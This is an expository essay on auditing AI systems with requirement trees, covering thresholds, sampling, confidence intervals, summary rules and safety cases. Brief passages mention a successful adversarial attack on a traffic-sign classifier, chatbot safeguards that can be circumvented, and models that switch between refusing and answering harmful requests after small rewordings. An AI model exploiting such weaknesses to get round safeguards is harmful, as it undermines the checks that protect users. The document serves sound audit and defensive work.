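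But developers have an interest in a low threshold. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, therefore want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before anyone measures anything. They regard this choice as a value judgement with consequences for liability, separate from the engineers' job of checking whether the system meets the threshold. According to them, none of the major AI frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, puts a number on acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. The proposal would make the threshold harder to change, but the authority would have to set a figure for each use.

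The French research project PRISSMA worked on self-driving transport from 2021 to 2024. Its final requirements, *Tests and Audit Requirements* by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, demand an acceptance threshold for every quantitative KPI and require the assessor to verify its relevance. In a note below the requirement, the project left open how to demonstrate that the chosen KPI is correct and whether its selection needs a justification at all.

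For now, the record should at least state who chose the threshold, on what date, and because of which risk. The date shows whether the choice came before the result.

### Which data, and under which conditions

Two honest testers can measure different accuracies for the same system if they choose different test data. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs and recognises 95 per cent of cats but only 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with pictures of 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94 per cent on average, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86. If the developer has promised 90 per cent, the program would pass with the first set of pictures and fail with the second.

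Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a random German pet is (3 × 85 + 4 × 95) / 7, or 90.7 per cent. Either tester could have worked this out from separate results for cats and dogs. If a report breaks its scores down like this, readers can adjust them to their own mix of cases.

Wiesbrock extends the idea to whole environments. For a self-driving train, the tester lists the kinds of weather, track, signals and obstacles that can occur, estimates how often each appears, and draws test cases in those proportions. Nobody knows all these frequencies, but Wiesbrock reports that even rough estimates worked significantly better in experiments than the usual method of covering combinations evenly.

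The record has to state which mix of test cases the tester used and why, because a realistic mix is not always the best one. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80 per cent of them blue and the rest red. On a random sample, it could score 80 per cent by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers use equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80 per cent requires at least 60 per cent on the red parts. The even mix makes failures on the rare colour count for more, but the score no longer predicts how often the program will be right in the factory. Régnier and colleagues similarly ask for "suitable" rather than representative data, because a test may need more rare events than occur on the road.

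The sign audit doesn't state its mix of classes. Its 2,580 pictures would divide evenly among the 43 classes at 60 each, so the auditors probably used 60 of each, as they did for the heat maps. In that case a rare sign counted as much as a common one, and 79 per cent is not the accuracy a driver would experience.

The test may also be unreliable because its rain was simulated with a filter. Schweighofer and colleagues say that one typical mistake they have found in audits is simulating operating conditions with filters instead of collecting pictures in those conditions. A filter may add convincing streaks but leave out the spray from a lorry or the water on the lens. The sign auditors say that experts would have to check the strength and structure of the drops. They also don't report the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures without rain. If that was 85 per cent, rain would explain only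 a small part of the errors, and the developers would need to fix something else first.

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) were more exact about conditions in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, an earlier study of the same sign collection. They set limits for each disturbance, such as rotations of up to 15 degrees, and counted a picture as a success only if the network got it right under every variation they considered. They left out pictures that the network misread even without a disturbance. Their scores are therefore not comparable with the 79 per cent for rain, although both are percentages of traffic signs.

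Disturbances can lower a network's score more in combination than alone. One network scored 94.7 per cent on shifted signs, 93.0 per cent on resized signs, and 85.5 per cent on signs that were both shifted and resized. Rain on a real road often comes with poor light and a dirty lens, so a leaf for rain alone may overstate how well the system performs in those conditions.

### How sure a result is

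Wiesbrock points out that a single wrong answer proves little about a trained network, because some wrong answers are always expected and nobody can repair them one at a time. Testers have to use a sample to estimate how often the network is wrong, and that estimate is never exact.

Suppose that the 2,580 rainy pictures are a random sample of all those the classifier could meet. Another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates by how much:

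*standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)*

Here p is the measured share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. For the sign audit, the standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 2,580), or about 0.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured accuracy, so it runs from about 77.4 to 80.6 per cent. If testers repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95 in 100 of these intervals would contain the true accuracy.

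The whole interval is far below 90 per cent, so the classifier did not fail through bad luck. The results for single signs are much less certain. With 60 pictures of a stop sign and the same score of 79 per cent, the interval runs from about 69 to 89 per cent.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. Ten pictures of the same sign, taken during one drive past it, are closer to one case than to ten. If the 2,580 pictures consisted of 258 such groups, and the network treated all pictures in a group alike, the interval would extend 5 points either way. The record should therefore include the number of separate signs or drives as well as the number of files.

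When a system makes no mistakes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The tester can instead calculate the chance of a perfect score. If the true accuracy is 90 per cent, the chance of getting n independent cases right in a row is 0.9 to the power of n, which is 5.2 per cent for 28 cases and 4.7 per cent for 29. Because the chance for 29 cases is below 5 per cent, and smaller still for any lower accuracy, 29 successes without a failure support the claim "at least 90 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence.

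In general, the number of cases has to satisfy

*aⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln a*

where a is the accuracy that the tester wants to show. For 99 per cent, the result is 299 cases. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the acceptable failure rate, which gives 30 and 300. The same approximation shows how demanding the aviation figure is. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

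If one case fails, the tester needs 46 cases instead of 29 to support 90 per cent, and 473 instead of 299 to support 99 per cent. The tester should also fix the number of cases in advance. Someone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 29 successes in a row from a mediocre system, and a record of only the last attempt will not show the earlier failures.

A good system can also easily fail a small test. A classifier with a true accuracy of 95 per cent meets a 90 per cent requirement, but it has only a 23 per cent chance of getting 29 cases right in a row. A developer who trusts the product therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test that allows some failures.

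Some methods need fewer cases because they make an additional assumption. The method Levy and Perl recommend changes a picture at random many times and records how confident the network is in the most likely wrong answer. It then assumes that these confidence values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and calculates how often the network would give a wrong answer. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the estimates differed from the exact failure rates by less than 1 per cent. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold everywhere. If a tester uses such a method, the report should include the check of the assumption, because the calculated failure rate may depend on failures that nobody has observed.

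### TÜV Austria's method

TÜV Austria bases its certification on tests of this kind. Its catalogue with the University of Linz dates from 2021. Nessler and colleagues set out three conditions: a precise definition of where the system will work, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent random samples. They explain the first with a kitchen knife. The knife's stated purpose is cutting vegetables, but a buyer wants to know how likely it is to fail to cut one when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. That likelihood would probably be different in a restaurant or in China.

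The 2025 white paper by Schweighofer and colleagues divides this definition into three parts. The developer describes how the inputs arise in practice, which technical conditions they must meet, such as camera resolution, and how a third party could draw a random sample of them. For the sign assistant, the sampling instructions might be to pick random minutes of heavy rain from a fleet's recordings and take the next sign that the car passes. No such description is completely precise, and two engineers may disagree about whether sleet is heavy rain. The white paper therefore uses a standard from product liability law, which is how an average informed user would understand the text.

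The testers assume that the system is not good enough unless the data refute this. In the white paper's example, the minimum is 90 per cent and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. If its true accuracy were exactly 90 per cent, it would do at least this well 11.7 per cent of the time. That is more than the 5 per cent the testers allow, so they can't confirm that it meets the minimum. With 188 correct answers out of 200, the score is still 94 per cent, but the probability drops to 3.2 per cent and the system passes.

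This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right for a product that can injure people. It also means that a fail can have two meanings, and only the interval shows which one applies. The system with 94 correct answers out of 100 might well be good enough, while the sign classifier was clearly below the minimum on its rainy pictures.

Developers can plan for this by using more test cases. A system with a true accuracy of 94 per cent passes the test with 200 cases only slightly more than half the time, but has an 80 per cent chance of passing with a little over 300. A few hundred randomly chosen photographs from real rain would therefore be better for judging the sign assistant than 2,580 filtered ones. The risk of at least one false pass grows with the number of tests, so under the white paper, auditors limit that risk for the whole set.

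Nessler and colleagues require test samples to be strictly independent of development. The tester should draw them after training has finished, and the developers must know nothing about them beforehand. This rules out fixed test sets, because anything developers can study or practise on eventually influences the product. The sign audit used a public collection that researchers have worked with for years, so it would not meet this condition. However, the auditors were trying out their requirements on a network they had trained themselves, which was not intended for use in a car.

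The 2023 paper calls for making such tests mandatory, and one of its three authors led AI services at TÜV Austria, which sells certification and so has an interest in that requirement. That interest does not affect whether the statistics are valid. The practical objection is cost, since each new version of a system may require new samples. The paper accepts that a big effort is often inevitable and allows some synthetic data or uneven sampling if the tester can justify it mathematically.

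Nessler and colleagues state that the method does not measure attacks, because an attacker chooses the inputs instead of drawing them at random. The 21 per cent in the sign audit therefore shows only that one particular attack succeeded, and a better one might leave even fewer correct answers. A fail in an attack test is stronger evidence than a pass, because a score of 95 per cent could have meant either that the classifier was robust or that the attack was weak.

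The record must also state the strength of the attack and the scale used to measure it. The sign auditors give a strength of 0.3 but no scale. If it means that each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker could turn mid-grey almost white, and people might notice the damage themselves. The auditors add that attacks on real signs are the larger threat and more important to test.

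### Passing on documents and pictures

Evidence-based tests need the same care, although they have no standard error. For Requirement 30, "three separate sets" might mean only that no file appears in two of them. Two photographs of the same sign, taken a fraction of a second apart, are different files but nearly the same picture. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against putting images from one video scene into different sets. Their published account doesn't list which recordings went into which set, so a reader has to trust that they avoided this.

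Such leaks also happen to experienced researchers. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known program for detecting pneumonia, which its developers trained and checked on 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They first split the X-rays at random, so some patients had X-rays in both the training data and the data used for checking, and the program could recognise the person instead of the disease. When they split the X-rays by patient, the program performed worse. An auditor who looked only for duplicate files would have missed the leak in the first version.

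A useful record for Requirement 30 would state what the auditor compared (files, scenes, signs or drives), how many items they examined and what they found. It should also say whether the developers processed the data before or after the split. If they select features or calculate averages on the complete data before the split, information from the test pictures gets into training even if no picture is in more than one set.

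The heat maps are weaker evidence. The classifier receives only cut-outs from the separate detector, so the sign is in the middle of almost every picture. A network that favoured the middle would produce similar heat maps, whether or not it had learned anything sensible about signs. Schweighofer and colleagues' list of typical mistakes includes becoming overconfident in a model because a heat map is centred on the object.

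More pictures wouldn't help. By the calculation above, 60 suitable heat maps without an exception would already support a claim about at least 95 per cent of the pictures in a class, but only about which parts of a picture the network uses. The "and/or" also made the auditors' condition very easy to meet. A network that recognised stop signs only by their red colour would have satisfied it, even if it confused them with other red signs.

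A better test would be one the network could realistically fail. The auditors could move the sign towards a corner and see whether the highlighted area follows it, or cover the figure on the sign and see whether the answer changes. The auditors mention that an automatic test could measure how much the background influences the decision. This would provide the missing metric, and someone could then justify a threshold for it. As long as the verdict depends on people looking at pictures, the record should at least include the number of reviewers, their instructions and how often they disagreed.

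### Version, procedure and evidence

The sign audit also shows how easily a report can leave unclear which system was tested. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention one network, the ResNet-18, when they describe their set-up, but they write in their summary that they examined two. A reader can't be sure whether they ran every test on both.

Two networks that fit the same description, such as "a network trained on German traffic signs", can perform very differently on the same test. Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on the same collection of signs, one with an accuracy of 99.0 per cent and the other with 97.4. When they allowed small changes to all the pixels at once, the less accurate network withstood them on about half the pictures and the more accurate one on virtually none.

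For a chatbot, the version includes the safeguards around the model. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active during a test, because a model tested only with them switched on can look less dangerous than it is once somebody gets around them. The procedure should include the exact wording of the questions. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after minor changes to the form of the request.

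An audit report must record more than a test's name, even for a well-known test, because developers may change the test before using it. When OpenAI tested its model o3 on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, it replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The change was probably an improvement, but if OpenAI had not disclosed it, a reader who compared the score with older ProtocolQA results would have been misled.

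The evidence link should lead to a stored copy that nobody can alter unnoticed. For the sign audit, a table of all 2,580 answers would let a reader calculate the accuracy for each sign, look for dangerous confusions and correct for the mix of classes. Alagarswamy and colleagues link to an overview of their test software, which helps a reader repeat the audit but not recount its results.

Some evidence, such as patient data or questions about making a pathogen, is too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government's AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

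## How results are summarised up the tree

Few readers will work through forty leaves to find out whether the pedestrian detector meets its duty. The auditor therefore has to combine the results of each node's children into a result for that node, level by level up to the top. The method for combining them is called the summary rule. Two auditors with identical measurements can reach opposite verdicts if they use different summary rules.

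Suppose the makers test an early prototype of the detector against a provisional threshold of 0.85. It finds 0.98 of the pedestrians in daylight, 0.96 at dusk, 0.95 in heavy rain and 0.70 at night. All four tests belong to one requirement, that the detector finds people in the conditions it was built for.

### Six rules and one example

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n children, t is the threshold, f is a lower limit for each child, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1.

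| Rule | The parent passes if | Result for the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| All children must pass | every sᵢ ≥ its own threshold tᵢ | Fail, because of the night test |
| Lowest child | min(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ t | Fail, with 0.70 |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ t | Pass, with 0.8975 for equal weights |
| Mean with a floor | the mean ≥ t and every sᵢ ≥ f | Fail, if the floor is 0.75 |
| Count of passes | at least m children pass | Three of four pass, so it depends on m |
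| Expert judgement | an expert gives it a high enough grade | Depends on the expert |

The first two rules give the same verdict whenever all the children share a threshold. Only the first works when the thresholds differ or when one child is a document review, because it uses only the children's verdicts. The second produces a number, so the reader can see that the prototype is far below 0.85 rather than just under it.

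If the scores are averaged, a detector that misses three in ten people at night passes with these scores as long as the night test has less than 43 per cent of the weight. If the car did half its driving at night and the auditor weighted the tests accordingly, the mean would drop to 0.83 and the node would fail. A developer can also raise an unweighted mean without improving the detector. Adding four more daylight tests with scores of 0.98 would lift it from 0.90 to 0.94.

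A floor prevents this only if it is high enough. The prototype fails with a floor of 0.75 but passes with one of 0.65, so the auditor has to justify the floor as carefully as the threshold. If the floor equals the threshold, every child has to pass and the mean no longer matters.

Counting passes ignores how badly a test failed, so a failing score of 0.84 counts the same as one of 0.10. Over several levels, it can also let a requirement pass when most of its tests failed. For example, if a requirement has three branches of three tests each, and every node passes when at least two of its three children do, then two passes in the first branch, two in the second and none in the third are enough for the requirement to pass, although five of the nine tests failed.

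Experts can consider things that no formula includes. Fraunhofer's catalogue, by Poretschkin and colleagues, has an expert auditor argue from the recorded gaps to a judgement. However, a second expert may argue differently.

A tree can use different rules at different nodes, as long as the report states which rule applies where.

### Putting results on a common scale

Rules that calculate with scores need all of them on the same scale. The prototype's four scores already are, because each is a share of pedestrians found, but a delay in milliseconds is not. One solution is to convert everything into verdicts, which hides whether a test passed narrowly or easily. Another is to choose a best and a worst value and work out where the measurement lies between them:

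*score = (worst − measured) / (worst − best)*

With a best delay of 100 milliseconds and a worst of 500, a delay of 200 milliseconds scores 0.75. If the worst value is 1,000 instead, the same delay scores 0.89. The score has risen past 0.85 even though the detector is no faster. A report that uses such scores should therefore print the best and worst values and the original measurement.

Grades have a similar problem. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Peylo, Slama and colleagues, 2022) sets out a German scheme also known as VDE SPEC 90012. The scheme has four levels: values such as transparency, criteria for each value, indicators for each criterion, and observables, which are the descriptions an assessor chooses from. Each observable has a grade from A to G, which the assessor converts to points from 0 (best) to 6.

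One indicator is how the system copes with failures of its parts. A system drops from A to B if it can't restore itself afterwards, and from C to D if it has no redundancy (spare parts that take over). Each step down lowers the score by one point. Averaging these points treats the steps as equally large, which they probably aren't for a car at speed.

Weights determine how much a gain on one test makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, one percentage point more in daylight makes up for one point less at night. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) weights its nine dimensions equally and calls this defensible for teaching people about the market. For deciding whether to adopt a product, it recommends choosing weights that fit the intended work, for example by asking people to compare the dimensions two at a time. Weights chosen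 this way reflect the priorities of the people asked, so if a carmaker asks only its customers, pedestrians have no say in how much the night test counts.

### Who averages and who refuses

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts averaging near the bottom of a tree, where a tester combines several data sets that measure the same property and has no reason to favour one of them. It objects to averaging different properties to rank models, because users disagree about which properties matter.

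*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that averages can hide a critical failure. In an example with ten equally weighted dimensions, one system scores 0 on the only critical dimension and 1 on the other nine, so its mean is 0.90. Another system scores 0.89 on all ten. The first ranks higher despite failing the critical dimension completely. Similar pairs exist for any positive weights, so careful weighting can't rule this out. The proof doesn't show how often real systems look like this. The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that have met the critical requirements, but must not be used to decide whether they have met them.

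Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence by the lowest of its three child scores. They give 0 to 3 points each for who controls the auditor, how little technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to forge. Suppose an AI auditor scores 3 for control and 3 for evidence, but 0 for technology because it runs on the same model as the system it checks. The mean would be 2, but the audit's grade is 0 because the auditor is likely to have the same blind spots as the system.

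Giving a parent the lowest score among its children can be too harsh if some of those children don't matter for the question at hand. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) uses eight properties to score how well an auditor can reconstruct an AI agent's decision from the surviving records. To avoid this problem, its headline figure is the lowest score among only the properties that a particular claim depends on. It also reports the mean as a measure of how complete the records are overall, but always alongside all eight scores.

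A compromise is to average the scores but cap the total when a critical score is too low. In *AgentAudit* (2026), the total is a weighted sum of ten scores between 0 and 100, but it can't exceed 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less. This catches severe failures, but a small change in one score can greatly change the total. With equal weights and nine perfect scores, a security score of 30 would give a total of 93, and a score of 29.9 would give 30. It is also odd that a low execution integrity score can cap the total. This score measures whether the agent keeps to the expected path, and it has the lowest weight of the ten because a deviation is not necessarily an error.

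*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) rejects weighted sums across its dimensions and asks for a profile with a separate result for each. Hallensleben (2023), who led the VDE project, presents such a profile as a label, with an A for privacy, a D for transparency and a B for fairness. A profile keeps more information than any total, but an authority that has to approve or refuse a product still needs a rule for turning the profile into a decision.

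The choice of rule should depend on whether a good result in one place can make up for a bad one elsewhere:

- It can't where people may get hurt or where the law sets a separate duty for each item. There, all children should pass. The lowest child suits the same requirements if readers need a grade as well as a verdict.
- It can where several tests measure the same thing, such as scores on three sets of daylight pictures. A mean is fine here.
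- It can within limits for qualities such as a smooth ride and a short journey. A mean with a floor suits these.
- It hardly matters for large numbers of small, similar checks, such as whether at least 98 of 100 labels in a sample are correct. Counting is enough.
- Nobody can say in advance where requirements conflict or the evidence has no natural scale. Those nodes need an expert, who should write down the reasons.

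### When several people or models give the scores

A single leaf may already contain a summary, because several judges have scored the same thing. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a tool for testing AI agents, takes the median of the judges' scores for each metric and then, by default, the plain mean across metrics. It also calculates a confidence value from the gap between the highest and lowest scores:

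*confidence = 1 − (highest − lowest) / 10*

If three judges give 9, 9 and 2 out of 10, the median is 9 and the confidence is 0.3. The median alone would hide the third judge's low score, and that judge may be the only one who noticed a problem, so the tool also records dissent. It warns the user if all the metrics have similar, high scores, since the test may have been too easy or the judges too lenient.

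High agreement is reassuring only if the judges are independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent opinions in a panel:

*independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are equivalent to no more than two independent ones. A correlation this high is realistic for AI judges, since Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine of them, from seven model families, were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

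*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* warns that very similar scores from human raters across unrelated dimensions point to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every score. The project had not kept its raters' individual scores, so it could not calculate how far they agreed. Auditors can avoid this by storing each rater's scores with the other evidence.

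### Missing results

If the makers never run the night test, the mean of the other three is 0.96, which is better than before. Anyone who expects a bad result would therefore gain by skipping the test. Depending on the missing result, the mean of all four could be anything from 0.72 to 0.97. The auditor can report this range, but the node has no verdict because the threshold lies inside the range.

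If all children must pass, the auditor can deal with gaps in a fixed order:

1. Remove the children marked "not applicable" and check the reason for each.
2. If any remaining child fails, the parent fails.
3. Otherwise, if any child is "not tested", so is the parent.
4. Otherwise, the parent passes.

Marking a parent "not tested" does not settle what happens to the product. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) addresses this for companies that want to try out self-driving vehicles on public roads. The company runs most of the tests, often in simulation, and reports only a grade for each to keep the details secret. An independent assessor runs physical tests where a result is missing or looks inconsistent, and makes some spot checks. If the company leaves out too many results, the vehicle fails automatically.

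This removes much of the incentive to leave tests out, but the procedure doesn't define "too many". An authority would have to set that limit beforehand. It should also list the tests that can't be omitted, because one missing night test can matter more than five missing daylight tests.

Incomplete tests are harder to spot than missing ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that repeatedly recorded the contents of 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the content, and in 74 of those cases the recording had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Such a record can be authentic but cover only the beginning of the content. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what the observer excluded.

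### Errors over many tests

Suppose a system meets all 50 requirements in a tree, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing it through bad luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that all of them pass is

*0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08*

If all children must pass, this flawless system will fail more than nine times in ten. Using the lowest child's result as the parent's result has the same weakness. If a detector finds exactly 90 per cent of pedestrians under each of 50 conditions, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the lowest of the 50 results will be about 85.5 per cent on average. Real tests often share data and equipment, so their errors tend to occur together, and the chance that the flawless system passes every test is higher than 8 per cent.

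False passes don't build up in the same way. If the system violates one requirement, and the test for it has a 5 per cent chance of missing the violation, the top node wrongly passes at most 5 per cent of the time, however many other tests there are. Readers who pick out single leaves face a greater risk of being misled, because if a system violated all 50 requirements, two or three of the tests would still pass on average. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore limit the risk of a false pass across the whole set of tests.

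An auditor can make a good system less likely to fail by chance in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. The figures below assume 50 independent tests whose results follow a bell curve. Before any adjustment, each test has a 5 per cent chance of failing a good system and a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad one.

| Remedy | Chance that a compliant system passes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger samples, so that each test wrongly fails only 0.1 per cent of the time | 95 per cent | About twice as many cases in every test |
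| Same samples, but lower pass marks with the same effect | 95 per cent | Each test misses a violation about 42 per cent of the time |
| Repeating each failed test once with new data | 88 per cent | Each test misses a violation about 10 per cent of the time |
| Allowing up to five failures | 96 per cent | Up to five real violations can get through |

Larger samples are the best remedy where the auditor can collect them. Lowering the pass marks requires no extra testing, but it leaves the tests with almost no value. Allowing five failures is reasonable for minor requirements but irresponsible for the braking test. The auditor has to choose a remedy before seeing the results.

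The same arithmetic can help an auditor who is looking for a widespread problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes questioning AI developers about work that AI has largely done for them, to find out whether anyone responsible understands it. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. If only one project in 20 would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits.

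### When conditions combine

The prototype scores 0.95 in rain and 0.70 at night, but none of its four tests covers a rainy night. If rain and darkness affect the detector independently, its score on a rainy night should be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67.

The product can be too high. For the traffic-sign network of Berghoff and colleagues, multiplying the scores for shifted and for resized signs gives 88.1 per cent, but the network scored only 85.5 per cent on signs that were both. The product can also be too low, because it counts twice the mistakes a system makes without any disturbance. If a detector is right 90 per cent of the time and two disturbances have no effect on it, the product predicts 81 per cent for the combination, although the detector would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

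Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Three disturbances, such as blur, brightness and zoom, with six levels each (including "none") can occur in 6³ = 216 combinations. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE, test only the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances and predict the 125 that have all three. Their program, TestifAI, works like this:

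1. The user chooses the disturbances and levels that could occur in practice.
2. The program tests the model with no disturbance, with each one alone and with every pair, and records whether each answer is right. It works through the pictures in batches and stops a test early once the score has settled.
3. From these answers it trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, to predict how often the model will be right at any combination of levels.
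4. The user asks about a range of conditions, such as strong blur with any brightness, and the program returns the mean of the measured and predicted scores.

If a statistical check shows that the pairs behave as the product rule predicts, simple multiplication can replace the random forest.

Arif and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They also ran all the combinations to compare the predictions with real results. For combinations of three or four disturbances, they report an aggregate error of less than 7 per cent. The program also needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer inferences (single runs of the model on one input). With 10,000 pictures, the full set of 216 tests takes 2.16 million inferences. Leaving out the triple combinations cuts that number by 58 per cent, and most of the further reduction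 comes from stopping early.

The low error is partly due to averaging, since many of the averages include combinations that the program had measured. In the one region made up entirely of untested triple combinations, all at level 3 or above, the error reached 0.109. With an error of that size, a system with a predicted score of 0.90 might actually score 0.79 and fail a threshold of 0.85. The program's answers are also plain means, which can hide a single disastrous combination among harmless ones. The predictions are most useful for deciding which triple combinations to test. Until those combinations are tested, the report should mark their leaves "not tested" and give the prediction as a note.

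The method also depends on pairs of disturbances showing most of what happens in larger combinations. If three disturbances together cause a failure that doesn't show up in any pair, the prediction will be wrong, although measuring a few combinations of three improves it. The method does not apply to digital attacks calculated from the network itself, because these have no natural levels as blur and rain do. Users also have to leave out combinations that make a sign unrecognisable to people, since misreading it is then hardly the network's fault.

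### Rules in use

Existing schemes mix these rules. Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for new cars, can be compared with VDE SPEC 90012 and the proposed comprehension audits:

| | What the reader gets | Where good results can offset bad ones | What one bad result can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Stars, plus a percentage for each area | Within an area | A weak area limits the stars |
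| VDE SPEC 90012 | A grade from A to G for each of five values | Within most criteria, and between the criteria of a value | A G for one criterion can still leave the value at C |
| Comprehension audit | Pass, conditional pass or failure, with results by topic | Between members of a team | One critical gap can fail the whole |

To earn a given number of stars from Euro NCAP, a car must reach a minimum percentage in every area, including the protection of adult occupants and of pedestrians. If five stars required 80 per cent for occupants and 70 for pedestrians, a car scoring 95 and 60 would not get five stars, despite its average of 77.5. These minimums give manufacturers a reason to improve a car's weakest area instead of perfecting its best one.

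De Gelder and Op den Camp think their procedure could serve such consumer tests too. They grade each test as fail, acceptable, fair or good. An "acceptable" result is a pass, but the assessor also records a non-conformity, which is a formal request to consider improvements. In their example, a vehicle starts with 100 points, loses one to three for each non-conformity and fails at zero, so many narrow passes can add up to a failure. However, the starting total has to suit the number of tests. With one non-conformity per test, a vehicle losing three points each time would need 34 tests to lose 100 points, so no vehicle could fail this way in their illustrative 14-test assessment.

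A failed test can also lead to a restriction instead of a refusal. A vehicle that fails only in poor light might be allowed to drive only between sunrise and sunset. For the prototype, which scored 0.70 at night, such a restriction would be more useful than any single number.

VDE SPEC 90012 uses a different rule at almost every step. If a system has several parts, such as two data sets, the worst one determines the indicator's grade. If two indicators are alternative ways to reach the same goal, the better one counts. The assessor leaves out indicators that don't apply, averages the points of the rest, and rounds the result to get a grade for the criterion. Regardless of the average, a G on a necessary condition gives the whole criterion a G, and an A on a sufficient condition gives it an A.

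There is no such override one level higher, where the assessor averages the grades for the criteria to get a grade for the value. Transparency has four criteria. If three of them get an A and the fourth a G, the average is 6 / 4 = 1.5 points, which rounds to 2, or a C. A system can therefore fail a necessary condition completely and still get a decent grade for transparency. Peylo and colleagues leave minimum grades to companies, users and authorities. VDE still presents the scheme as one of four building blocks for demonstrating trust in AI. An authority that relies on it should set minimum grades for the criteria as well as the values.

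In a comprehension audit, a team passes on an important aspect of its project if at least one member can explain it, but a critical gap in any aspect fails the whole team. The audit therefore takes the best result among the members for each aspect, and then the worst result across the aspects. This makes sense for a team because members can understand different parts of the project, as long as someone understands each part. Because one critical gap is enough for a failure, the auditors' view of what is critical can decide the result.

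A gap in a less important part leads to a conditional pass, with a deadline for closing it. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the work. If the meeting with the auditors doesn't take place in time, the result is "Unable to Assess", which has the same consequences as a failure until the meeting happens, so a team can't avoid them by postponing it. Bodkin and colleagues also require the report to break the grade down by topic, such as design, implementation and analysis of results, and to give the evidence for each claim.

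## Whether passing every test shows that the system is safe

Suppose the invented pedestrian detector passes every test in its tree, and its maker wants to put it on the road. To get from those passes to a safe product, the maker needs an argument:

1. The requirements cover the hazards.
2. Each test measures its requirement.
3. Results under test hold in use.
4. Results for components carry over to the whole system.
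5. Therefore, a tree in which every node has passed shows acceptable safety.

Even if the four premises are true, a bad system can pass by luck, but auditors can calculate how likely that is. The premises are harder to deal with because they are claims about the tree itself, and no verdict inside the tree can establish them.

### Requirement trees and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It looks much like a requirement tree, with one statement at the top and evidence at the bottom. But while the lines in a requirement tree show how each item is divided into parts, the lines in a safety case show which items support the statement above them, and whoever writes the safety case must explain why they support it.

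Engineers often draw safety cases in goal structuring notation. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how narrower goals support it, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Contexts, assumptions and justifications have symbols of their own, and a further symbol marks a claim that still needs support. For the rain test, part of a safety case might look like this:

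- Goal: The detector finds enough pedestrians in heavy rain.
  - Context: German town streets, in a car that also has radar.
  - Assumption: The radar catches nine in ten of the people the camera misses.
  - Strategy: Argue from the test result, the test pictures and the test computer.
    - Goal: The detector found at least 97 per cent of pedestrians in the test. Solution: the test record.
    - Goal: The pictures represent heavy rain on those streets. Solution: the sampling record.
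    - Goal: The detector gives the same answers on the car's own computer. No solution yet.

Only the first of the three lower goals has a leaf in the requirement tree. The other two give the reasons a good test result should make anyone trust the car, and one of them is still missing.

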